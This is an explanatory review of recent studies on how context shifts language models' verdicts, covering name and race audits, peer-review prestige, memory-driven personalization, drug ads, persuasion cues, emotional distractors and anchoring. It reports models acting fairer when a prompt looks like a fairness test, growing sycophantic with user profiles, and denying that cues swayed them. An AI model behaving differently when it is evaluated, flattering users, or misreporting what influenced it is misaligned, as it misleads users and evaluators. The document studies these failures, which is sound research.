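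Shafiei and colleagues call this performative compliance, meaning that the model is fair when the prompt looks like a fairness test and less fair otherwise. They argue that a general disturbance, such as a harder prompt, would have increased switches in both directions equally, but the increase could have been unequal. Men and White people also fared worse in the puzzle prompts, which looks more like an effect of the puzzle than hidden prejudice against minorities. A puzzle about something unrelated to identity, such as the color of four hats, would help distinguish these explanations, but the three main conditions don't include one.

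Other audits support the narrower conclusion that models seem to react to the race label itself. Claude 2.0 favored non-white people more when the prompt stated race than when names implied it. In the pain study, the significant differences in favor of Black patients also appeared only with stated race. A test that states race therefore can't show how a model will treat an application that gives only a name. But when researchers replaced labels with names, they usually found a smaller gap or none, rather than a hidden bias against minorities.

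### Tone, stigma and summaries

A patient's writing style is also a cue. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) contains patient cases with altered gender, writing style or format, along with clinicians' and models' judgments of whether the patient can manage at home, needs a visit or needs further resources. Style is hard to test cleanly because rewriting a message in a different tone can hide or play down a symptom, in which case a different recommendation may be correct.

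Social stigma may affect some medical decisions more than race does. Young and Matthews describe an audit of emergency triage, checked against real patient outcomes, in which a psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance status did not. In another audit they cite, stigmatizing language in the notes pushed models toward less aggressive treatment. Some of these facts about patients can be medically relevant, so it is harder to say how much influence they should have.

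A name can also affect hiring decisions indirectly, through a summary of the applicant's résumé. According to *Bias in the Tails* (2026), models frame these summaries slightly differently depending on the applicant's name, and the differences make later hiring decisions less stable. Removing the name only before the final decision would therefore not prevent this effect.

### Famous universities in peer review

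Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for ten papers published in a leading science journal. They attached 40 invented author names and four real universities to the papers: Harvard, Stanford, and a lesser-known public university in the same state as each. The model produced 402,500 responses, including some to papers shown without author information.

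Revealing an author on the same paper lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. The author's university had a larger effect than race or gender. Papers from less prestigious universities received lower quality scores in the physical, biological and social sciences, and at the editor stage this result held after correction for multiple tests. The effects of prestige on rejection were smaller and mostly not robust. A less prestigious affiliation hurt women more than men, in both the reviewer's quality scores and its recommendations to reject.

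A university's reputation might be weak evidence about an unread paper. It should count for much less when the reviewer has the full text, and many journals hide authors' affiliations for that reason. Howell and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to correct for race and gender but not for institutional status. Their audit covers one model from July 2024, but they cite another audit in which nine models reviewing machine-learning papers consistently favored highly ranked institutions.

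### How large a gap could the audits miss?

Recent evidence rules out large average gaps in how the models tested treat people with different names on short, clean files. In hiring decisions, Vohra and Ravikiran estimate that Black-named applicants received a "yes" 0.2 percentage points less often than White-named ones, with a plausible range from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. A gap of 0.5 points would mean 5,000 fewer interviews if a screening tool judged a million Black applicants, though its effect on any single decision would be tiny.

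The medical evidence is less precise. In one emergency department, 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain received an opioid, a gap of 11 points. On the expert's cases, Young and Matthews could rule out a gap of more than 10 points in how often models offered an opioid in 229 of 238 comparisons. But many models offered the drug to nearly everyone, which left little room for a gap. On the six drafted cases, the study could have missed gaps of about 20 points in the four models they examined first.

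These limits apply only to the models and prompts tested. The pain study used several small or inexpensive models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and required short answers in a fixed format. Real applications and medical notes are longer and contain many cues at once. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against bias stopped working in hiring prompts once they added realistic context. Models may also get better at inferring race from a name. GPT-5.2 recognized names as Black more often than the much smaller Llama model did. An audit that finds no gap today may therefore need repeating with the next model.

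## Do earlier conversation and stored memories shift later answers?

Material left in the context window from earlier can shift a model's later answers. This includes previous verdicts, documents the model read for another task, and notes about the user saved by a memory feature. Short user profiles often have the largest effect, mainly by making the model agree with that user more.

### Grading many items in one conversation

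A company that uses an LLM judge can save money by sending it many items in one long conversation, but this leaves every earlier verdict in the context window. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how earlier verdicts affect later yes-or-no judgments about whether a piece of code is ready for use, a forum comment is appropriate, or a meal is healthy. Twelve models judged 21 items of each kind in a fresh context, and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The experiment repeated each condition ten times, for a total of 84,088 calls.

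In 15.3% of cases, a model's most common answer after such a history differed from its most common answer in a fresh context. The rate was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. These figures probably include only a little noise, because a model's repeated answers in a fresh context agreed with each other about 97% of the time.

The direction of the shift needs care. Temkit concludes that a history pulls verdicts toward its own majority, and that histories on the whole push models toward "no" by about five percentage points. The paper's numbers point the other way. Its score measures the change in the chance of "no" after mostly negative and balanced histories, but the change in the chance of "yes" after mostly positive ones. Expressed in one direction, the results are:

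| Earlier answers | Score in the paper | Change in the chance of "yes" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 |
| Half and half | −0.101 | +10.1 |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 |

Every kind of history made "yes" more likely, and a mostly negative one did so most. The five-point figure comes from averaging scores that point in different directions:

(−0.113 − 0.101 + 0.053) / 3 = −0.054.

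Averaging the right-hand column instead gives a shift of about 9 points toward "yes". The raw counts are consistent with this reading. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" ten times out of ten in a fresh context, but approved it every time after ten mostly negative verdicts.

The earlier verdicts may have worked as examples of what standard to apply. They were all correct, and the rejected code had gross faults such as passwords written into the program, so ordinary code may have looked better by comparison. In a fresh context, GPT-4.1 Nano gave the test code only a 13% chance of "yes" on average, although Temkit had written two thirds of it to be good or borderline. Some of the shifts may therefore have corrected verdicts that were too harsh. A follow-up with two small models fits this explanation. When 50 trivia questions replaced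 50 balanced verdicts on code, the shift fell from 30 points to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 in Llama 3.2 3B. Earlier verdicts clearly matter more than the length of the conversation. But even if the history makes verdicts more accurate on average, the same pull request can pass or fail depending on which batch it is in.

The effect was larger for items that a model had answered inconsistently in a fresh context. The standardised effect, which is the average score divided by the spread of the scores, was 0.36 for items with very mixed answers and 0.15 for items that had always drawn the same answer. Five earlier turns had the same average effect as fifty, although Llama 3.2 3B's probability of "yes" kept rising from five turns to fifty. Temkit also reports that five mostly negative turns have the same effect anywhere in a 50-turn conversation. But the other 45 turns were balanced verdicts,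 which produce nearly the whole shift by themselves, so that test can't show much about whether position matters.

A single author wrote both the paper and its test items. Five outside raters often disagreed about which pieces of code were good. Overall, 7% of the answers contained no clear "yes" or "no", but the share was 28% for Qwen3 30B and 22% for Claude Opus 4.6. The reported overall standardised effect is 0.17, but it could be anywhere between 0.03 and 0.32, depending on how those answers would have turned out. The effect was also 0.17 for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, so it isn't confined to small models.

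### Long arguments and long books

Earlier verdicts are short and similar, but assistants also read long arguments and documents, which could change the positions they state afterwards. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* by asking models a question, giving them a task, and then asking again. They use "belief" to mean only observable behavior, either the answer a model gives or the action it chooses.

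Some of the activities were deliberate attempts to change the model's position. In a debate, two models argued opposite sides. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to win over another with a set technique, such as supplying information or appealing to empathy. The questions concerned moral dilemmas, and requests that one model would accept and the other refuse. The remaining activities were ordinary work. Models read up to 80,000 words of political writing, such as *The Conservative Mind* or *Development as Freedom*, or researched such material on the web. They then answered survey questions about issues like gun control and single-use plastics. The table gives the share of stated answers that changed:

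| Model | After debate (%) | After persuasion with information (%) | After reading (%) | After web research (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |

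The two halves of the table use different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much stronger persuasion is than reading. Models already disagreed on the safety requests in the first half, so those answers may have been easier to shift.

The survey questions were the same after reading and after research, so the two results can be compared directly. The research agents changed their answers less, perhaps because they kept only short excerpts and summaries. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after research, so merely asking it twice probably changes no more than roughly that share. Most of the 13.5% that changed after reading is therefore probably due to the text. The stated answers moved toward the text's politics.

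The evidence on actions is weaker. Geng and colleagues gave the models small tasks in which each available tool implied a political stance. GPT-5 switched sides in 10.1% of these tasks after reading and in 9.9% after research, and the two rates differed by less than five points in every model. Much of this switching may be noise. In the persuasion task, stated answers changed mostly in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

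Changing an answer after ten rounds of argument isn't necessarily a mistake, since the arguments may be good. A political book may likewise contain evidence about gun control. Geng and colleagues tried to test whether such relevant content explains the changes by blanking out up to 200 of the sentences most similar in meaning to each question. In this smaller experiment, conservative texts still changed 83% to 90% of Grok 4's answers. The researchers conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its information on the topic. But ten relevant sentences, without the rest of the book, changed 77% of the answers. Since the relevant sentences and the remaining text each changed most answers on their own, the experiment doesn't show which has more influence in a whole book.

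### When a memory should change the answer

Companies add memory to their products so that what a user said earlier can change later answers. For example, a user who mentioned being vegetarian in March doesn't want a beef stew recipe in June.

One way to separate welcome changes from errors is to use a counterfactual pair, which means replacing the remembered fact with its opposite and checking whether the right answer changes too. A good dinner suggestion for the vegetarian would be different if they loved steak, so that memory should affect the suggestion. Whether rent control reduces the supply of housing doesn't depend on whether the person asking is a landlord or a tenant, so remembering which they are shouldn't change the model's conclusion, though it may affect the presentation. An economist can get a more technical explanation than a schoolchild, provided that both get the same answer.

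Whether a stored memory is relevant depends on the question, not just the topic. Whether a user has kidney disease matters for "Can I take ibuprofen?" but not for "What kind of drug is ibuprofen?" Requests for advice often involve both kinds of question. If a user describes a quarrel with a roommate and asks who was in the wrong, a memory that the user is shy may be relevant to how to apologise, but not to who owes the apology.

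### Memory and agreement

Models fail this test most often by siding with the user. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten stories of personal conflict from a Reddit forum, each ending in a question such as "Was I wrong?" The forum's readers had judged the narrator to be at fault in every story. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the narrator had done anything wrong.

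Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time. Adding a memory profile, a short summary of what a student's chats had revealed, raised the rate by about 45 percentage points. Profiles also raised the rate by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4, from 36%, and by 16 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, from 73%. The full conversations changed these three models' rates by only 2 to 12 points. For Llama 4 Scout, conversations raised the rate by 25 points, while profiles made no significant difference. Neither significantly changed GPT 5.1's rate.

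The prompt that introduced a profile also told the model to personalise its answer, and the researchers suggest that this instruction may contribute more to the large effect of profiles than the facts about the user do. Two other results fit that idea. Agreement did not vary significantly with how accurately a model had understood a student's personality. Unrelated ChatGPT-generated chats with no information about any user also increased agreement, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

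The results were different for political explanations. The students rated how closely explanations of policies on topics such as taxes and immigration matched their own views. Adding their conversations to the context made no significant difference on average in the two models tested. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations matched the student's views more closely, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A model has to work out someone's politics to slant an explanation toward their views, but it doesn't need that information to flatter them.

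Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested these two factors, a match with the user and social context in general, more directly in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim. Before testing any model, they recorded whether each claim was, for example, false, disputed or impossible to verify from outside. They counted agreement as a failure only when the claim called for correction or qualification. Their automated grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of the examples in its first check.

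Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. A conversation that revealed a user's personality also raised agreement, even when the conversation came from a different person. Long, general analytical text slightly lowered it. So the effect requires neither extra length nor a match with the user, though the matching profile raised agreement the most.

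The 7-point increase is far smaller than the 45-point increase Jain and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, questions and definitions of failure all differ, but the smaller figure comes from many more questions and models. The results for impersonal context do seem to conflict, since it increased agreement in some of Jain and colleagues' models but reduced it in this study. The format may be responsible. Jain and colleagues used chats in which an assistant helps a user, and a model may be more likely to keep accommodating the user after such a chat than after an analytical essay.

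### Memories that have nothing to do with the question

Agreement is one way for a memory to intrude. A model may also bring up a fact from another part of the user's life. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 models on both problems, with 4 to 16 stored memories in the instructions at the start of the prompt. They added 100 questions for which a memory was useful, because a model that ignored all memories would otherwise get a perfect score. Some of the results were:

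| Model | Memory from another domain distorted the answer (%) | Answer gave in to a stored belief or trait (%) | Useful memory missed or only partly used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 59 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 88 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 87.5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 86 | 100 | 5 |

The median failure rates across all the models were 53% for the first problem and 97% for the second. These rates overstate how often an ordinary user would run into trouble, because the researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a case as failed if even one of three answers was bad. A 53% rate means that between 22% and 53% of single answers failed, depending on how concentrated the failures were in particular cases. For 97%, the range is 69% to 97%. The comparison between models is more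 informative than the absolute rates. Claude Opus 4.5 used nearly all the helpful memories and still let in relatively few from other domains, so a model can do both. None of the 18 models handled stored beliefs well.

The content of the memories mattered. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave each question a set of memories from another case, failures from unrelated domains became 2 to 12 times less common. A memory is most likely to affect an answer inappropriately when it is loosely related to the question, much as distractors on a similar subject lowered accuracy in question answering.

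Many products search stored memories and insert only those that seem relevant, but irrelevant ones can still get through. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared models without memory with the same models attached to four memory systems. The versions with memory did 26% to 61% worse on a combined score for irrelevant mentions, sycophancy and repetitive answers. Part of this drop was inevitable, since a model without memories can't mention irrelevant ones. The rest occurred because the systems retrieved memories even for questions that had nothing to do with the user. Per token, the models then gave these memories more than twice as much attention as the question, though attention is only a rough guide to influence.

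Similarity is also a poor test of relevance. Hu and colleagues included "baiting" questions, which resemble something in the user's history but aren't about the user. One system retrieved memories for them with an average similarity of about 80%. Pulipaka and colleagues tried admitting only memories with a similarity of at least 60% to the question. The first kind of failure fell from 50% to 0%, and giving in to stored beliefs fell from 88% to 14%. But the models then missed useful memories in 97% of the cases that needed them, up from 20%. When a language model chose the memories instead, only 27% of those cases failed, but the rate of giving in to stored beliefs was almost the same as with no filter.

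Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested which component of personalization causes harm by giving 13 models a profile of the user, passages retrieved from past conversations, both, or neither. On a scale where 100 means no unnecessary personal references, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12 with a profile and 99.6 with retrieved passages. GPT-5.4-mini scored 97 even with a profile. The profile was also the main cause of sycophancy. However, its larger apparent effect is partly due to the study's design, because the profile was always present, while the retrieval system first checked whether a question called for a search.

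Some of these changes affected the content of answers as well as their tone. Profiles lowered accuracy on mathematics, common-sense and general-knowledge questions by up to 4.3%, although the right answers did not depend on the user. When asked for advice without a profile, GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the options that would have been useful to the user. With a profile, it mentioned only 34%. On questions that called for a neutral answer, reversing the preference in the profile reversed 94.8% of the responses.

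Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to consider first whether it needed the personal information raised its score for avoiding irrelevant references from 21.5 to 81. Its score for resisting sycophancy rose only from 0.4 to 21, compared with 55 when it had no personal information. A model can evidently stop mentioning a user's preferences while still favoring them in its answers. Wang and colleagues add that the changes they count as risks may be welcome in other settings, such as when a companion app adapts its tone to a user's mood.

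### Recognising an irrelevant memory and using it anyway

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, found that when a model misuses a memory, it can often identify that memory as out of place if asked. Suppose a user likes jokes and emojis, and asks for a letter to the tax office. The researchers gave models stored preferences of this kind and asked only which ones applied. On one test set, Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99% of the preferences that didn't apply. When asked to write the response, the same model used such preferences heavily, with a leakage score of 9.44 out of 10.

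The models still encoded which preferences applied while processing a request for an answer, since simple classifiers trained on their internal activations could predict this. But when Jang and colleagues asked the models to label each preference and then respond, all in one prompt, the labels got worse. Ministral-3-8B correctly rejected 84% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to decide which applied, but only 19% when it also had to answer. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test set, responses followed a wrong label more often than they ignored a correct one.

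A model could make such errors because it has become worse at telling the two kinds of preference apart or more likely to answer "apply" to everything. To separate these possibilities, Jang and colleagues scored each preference by the log-odds of "apply", where a score above zero favours applying it. If a suitable preference scores +2 and an unsuitable one −2, the model applies the first with a probability of 88% and the second with a probability of 12%. If the request for an answer then adds 3 to both scores, they become +5 and +1, and the probabilities rise to 99% and 73%. The gap between the scores is still 4, so the model distinguishes the two preferences as well as before. But both scores are now above zero, so it will usually apply the unsuitable preference too, for example by putting a joke in a letter to the tax office.

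Merely telling the model that it would have to answer afterward raised the scores by 0.3 to 5.2 on average, depending on the model and test set. Telling it that it would have to print a fixed phrase instead raised them little and often lowered them, so the extra step alone can't explain the increase. The ability to rank suitable preferences above unsuitable ones changed by no more than the margin for noise in nearly every case.

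This explains what happens when a model decides and answers in one prompt, but it is less certain that the same bias causes most leakage in everyday use, where nobody asks for labels. For Gemma-4-31B, adding the request for labels cut leakage from 9.44 to 1.83, even though its labels had become somewhat less accurate. Much of its usual leakage may therefore occur because the model never makes an explicit decision. Gemma's leakage was just as high with its thinking mode on, so more reasoning did not substitute for that decision.

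Two repairs followed from the diagnosis. The first is to subtract the average shift from each score before the model chooses a label. This raised Ministral-3-8B's rate of correct rejections on the first test set from 15% to 71%, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. The second, which needs no such access, is to have the model label the preferences in a separate call and then add its labels to the prompt for the answer. Compared with asking only for an answer, this lowered leakage in all 12 combinations, in Gemma's best case from 9.44 to 1.06. The improvement was much smaller, between 0.9 and 1.8 points, when models had to infer the preferences from earlier conversation instead of reading them as plain statements. In that setting, they correctly rejected only 66% to 75% of the unsuitable preferences, even when labeling them was their only task.

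## Can advertisements, emotional scenes and stray opinions steer a verdict?

Advertisements, emotional scenes and stray opinions can all steer a model's verdict, but by very different amounts. In recent experiments, a drug advertisement moved about one recommendation in eight toward the advertised drug, while an unpleasant scene changed a strong model's moral choices by about one percentage point. Unlike meaningless filler, which raises some answers and lowers others, such material tends to push many answers the same way, so it is useful to anyone who can put it in the context window.

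### A drug advertisement before the case

In November 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested whether drug ads affect language models' treatment choices. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes the design. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic read 33 physician-written patient cases, either alone or right after a real, clearly labeled drug ad. The patient and the treatment options stayed the same. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the ad and 47.6% with it.

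The effect varied widely around this average, depending on the company. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026) reports that the ad raised the advertised drug's share by more than 20 points in all three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's models. It had no net effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6. The share went from 0% to 100% in four combinations of model and case, two of which involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure. The ad only described the product and contained no request to recommend it.

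Much of the shift toward advertised drugs occurred among treatments that all suited the patient, and the ads did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. Omar and colleagues did not study whether the changed advice affected prescriptions, costs or patients' health.

If each ad makes the model recommend the advertised drug more often, the recommendation depends partly on who bought the space. That is a concern even when several drugs suit the patient equally well. An ad's facts may be true and useful, but the seller chose them, and a rival would choose different ones. The experiment used one ad at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when rivals advertise side by side.

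The recommendations without ads weren't necessarily neutral either. Even with no ad, the models chose the drug that the ads promoted 35% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from a random choice among four drugs. It may have been the better drug in some cases, or just the better-known one. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) reports on another study, in which five models favored familiar brands over products with the same active ingredient. Past marketing may therefore influence a model through its training data, even with no ad in the context window.

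Readers would rarely notice the influence. When the models explained their choices, only 29.9% of responses mentioned the ad, and the share ranged from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's claims, compared with 19.4% for other responses. This gap is weaker evidence of the ad's influence than it seems, because anyone recommending a drug will list its benefits, which the ad also lists.

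### Why a known direction can be exploited

Suppose two pieces of text each change 10 out of 100 recommendations. One moves five toward a company's drug and five away from it, while the other moves all ten toward it. Both have the same flip rate, but only the second is worth paying for. The company doesn't need to know which patients it will affect or how the model works to benefit from it.

Asking a model the same question many times and taking the majority answer protects well against random errors, but it doesn't help against a shift in one direction and can amplify it. Suppose a model recommends a drug 45% of the time without an ad and 55% of the time with it. The ad then raises the chance that the drug wins a majority of 101 runs from about 16% to 84%.

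Accuracy tests are unlikely to detect the problem either if the favored answer is acceptable. A hospital could check every recommendation against clinical guidelines and find nothing wrong, even as one manufacturer's share kept growing.

*Advertising in AI systems* (2025) distinguishes ads that don't affect the system's main answer from "generative" ads, where sponsored information shapes the answer. The drug experiment suggests that an ad can easily shape the answer by accident, even if it only describes a product, when its text enters the model's context window.

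Sometimes the company running the chatbot wants the model to favor a sponsored product. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier experiment in which most leading models recommended a sponsored flight, at roughly twice the price, when their standing instructions included a hint about the sponsorship. A model that does this may be correctly following its operator's wishes, but the harm to the user is clearer than in the drug example because a cheaper flight was available.

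### Surveys, wishes and rumours

A single sentence about what other people prefer can also sway a model's choice. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort and colleagues asked models from five families to make each choice three times, with no cue, with a cue favoring one option, and with the same cue favoring the other. The cues included a survey said to favor one group, a user's own preference, and something the user thought they had heard. The choices came from triage dilemmas about whom to save, the BBQ test of stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral problems.

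| Test | Average shift with a cue (points) | Change when the same prompt was rerun (points) | Significant effects that went the wrong way (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 15.0 | 1.1 | 17.7 |
| BBQ | 17.7 | 1.7 | 10.5 |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

The shifts were far larger than noise, and some were very large. In one set of BBQ questions about age, DeepSeek chose a given group 47% of the time without a cue. Adding one sentence about which group a thoughtful assistant would favor changed that share to 2% or 95%, depending on the group named.

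Some of these cues are relevant, though. A sentence about what a thoughtful assistant would do is close to an instruction. A user's stated preference is evidence of what the user wants, and a model that must choose between two groups of strangers has little other information to use. The survey and the rumour are better tests of irrelevant information, because an answer can be popular without being right.

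The survey and the rumour were also the cues that most often backfired, pushing the model away from the option they supported. On BBQ, 73% of the significant effects for GPT-5.2 without reasoning were backfires, while DeepSeek had almost none. Backfiring does not protect a model from manipulation, because someone who has tested the model can predict a consistent reversal just as they can predict consistent agreement.

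Matching cues for opposing groups also don't reliably cancel each other out. In about 40% of the triage and BBQ conditions where a model had shown no clear preference, it responded significantly more to a cue for one group than to the matching cue for the other. The model would have appeared impartial in a test without cues. For the same reason, two rival advertisers with equal budgets might get unequal results.

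Blandfort and colleagues then asked the models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. In 78% of trials from conditions where the cue significantly backfired, the model identified the cue and denied that it had made any difference. Some of those denials may be true, because if a cue reduces how often a model picks an option from 50% to 30%, most individual answers would have been the same without it. Still, the result shows that asking a model is a poor way to find out whether a cue had an effect.

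Reasoning weakened the effect of a user's preference or an emotional appeal, but it greatly strengthened the effect of three worked examples that all favored one group.

### An unpleasant scene before a moral choice

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested scenes that have nothing to do with the decision, unlike those cues, which at least mention the options. They selected 30 short stories and 30 pictures from collections that psychologists use to study emotion, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. In one pleasant story, someone makes breakfast on a Saturday morning. In an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs a person's sleeve outside a train station. The researchers left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which could excuse someone from their ordinary duties.

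Each story came before a moral choice, joined to it by the word "Later". In the clear-cut cases, one option was plainly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. The table gives the average probability of the option that follows the moral rule:

| Model | No story (%) | Pleasant (%) | Neutral (%) | Unpleasant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
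| Qwen3-4B | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

The shift of "over 30%" in the paper's abstract is the maximum, and it comes from the smallest model, Llama. Its score fell by 29.7 points after the unpleasant stories, which is 31% of its starting value. But neutral stories, such as one about brushing one's hair, lowered it by 20.5 points on average, so the unpleasant content added 9.2 points to the drop. Qwen3-4B gives better evidence of an emotional effect, because only the unpleasant stories lowered its score.

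GPT-4.1's probability of choosing the wrong option rose by only about one percentage point, from 0.18% to 1.25%, but that is about a sevenfold increase, which could matter in a system that makes millions of decisions. The pictures had weaker effects, of little more than a point, in the two small models that could process them.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) added details about consequences, emotions or relationships to moral scenarios. These details, which can be good reasons to break a rule, mostly made models 5 to 15 points more likely to break one. An unrelated scene shifted GPT-4.1's judgments much less, although the two experiments used different scenarios.

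Shaw and colleagues report that unpleasant stories make models judge other people more harshly, but the effect varies by model and task. Qwen3-4B called everyday actions wrong 33% of the time after an unpleasant story, compared with 12% without one. For GPT-4.1, however, neutral stories increased disapproval more than unpleasant ones did. On longer dilemmas from Reddit, Qwen3-4B was less harsh after an unpleasant story, blaming the narrator alone in 12% of cases, compared with 49% without a story.

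The researchers compare their results with situationism, the view in psychology and philosophy that circumstances explain people's conduct better than character does. Its supporters cite experiments in which shoppers were more helpful near pleasant smells, such as the smell of cinnamon rolls, and passers-by were less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Critics question those experiments or reply that stable virtue exists but is rare.

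The table fits that last reply at least as well as it fits situationism. With no story, all four models looked almost equally reliable. After an unpleasant story, they ranged from 66.5% to 98.8%, so the outcome depended heavily on the model as well as the circumstances. But Shaw and colleagues warn against concluding that models have character traits the way people do.

Another possible explanation for the small models' choices is that they were predicting human behavior. The prompt describes what has just happened to "you" and asks what you would do. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B's reasoning included how a person in a bad mood was likely to act. If so, the scene was relevant to the prediction. This explanation works less well for the everyday actions, where the prompt asked directly whether something was wrong.

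### A low score from an earlier round

Even a plainly arbitrary number can sway people's judgments, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% after seeing 10 and 45% after seeing 65.

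*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges for a similar effect. Eight models graded 20 texts of decent quality from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, a note said that the text was a revision and gave the attempt number and an earlier score. That score was a random number below 4, unrelated to the text's quality.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of texts passed (points) |
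|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 (within chance) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 (within chance) | +4.2 (within chance) |

A model that resists one kind of influence can evidently still be swayed by another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop in score, though it was one of the models that the drug ads did not sway on average.

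It isn't clear that this is anchoring in the usual sense, where an earlier score of 3.5 should produce a higher grade than an earlier score of 0.5. When Kapetanovic and colleagues examined grade probabilities for a few models and tasks, the note's presence mattered much more than the number in it. The judges may have reacted mainly to being told that the text had failed before. The design can't separate the effect of the score from that of the rest of the note. It also can't show whether a high earlier score would raise grades, because none was above the pass mark.

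An earlier grade could also be relevant. The judges had no information showing that it was random, and a real grade would be some evidence about a text, though less about a revised version of it. But people who ask for a second grade usually want an independent one. In a further test on a company's own data, with human labels as the reference, a wrong earlier label prevented 48% of error corrections and turned about 10% of correct judgments into wrong ones.

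Anchoring seems to depend on how confident a model is. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which confident models resisted anchors even when they were wrong, while unsure models shifted towards them even when their own estimates were accurate. Results also vary with the set-up. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tested anchoring under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, anchor, question and statistical rule to illustrate how researchers' choices can lead to different conclusions. A single experiment on 20 texts therefore can't establish how strongly LLM judges generally respond to earlier scores.

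### Is it irrelevant that a plan is already in force?

Models can also anchor on the status quo. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study of 11 models and nearly 55,000 prompts about cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy. When asked whether to go ahead with a plan, the models answered yes 70% of the time if the plan was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new.

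The fact that a plan is already in force is often a reason to keep it, so this preference is not always a bias. People have bought equipment and signed contracts on the assumption that the plan will continue, and abandoning it wastes some of that. An existing plan has also been tried in practice, while a new one may have undiscovered faults. Seth Wynes, a professor at Waterloo who discusses the findings, says that favoring the status quo might be very good elsewhere, for example with proven medical advice, but that dealing with the climate requires change.

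That last argument is about the results of the advice, so it doesn't show that the models reasoned badly. A better argument would be that the gap is too large to be explained by the drawbacks and risks of switching. The 70% and 34% figures don't show whether this is true, because they don't separate those drawbacks and risks from a mere preference for keeping things as they are. Sycophancy may also explain some of the gap, since the university describes the models as reinforcing decisions that users had already made.

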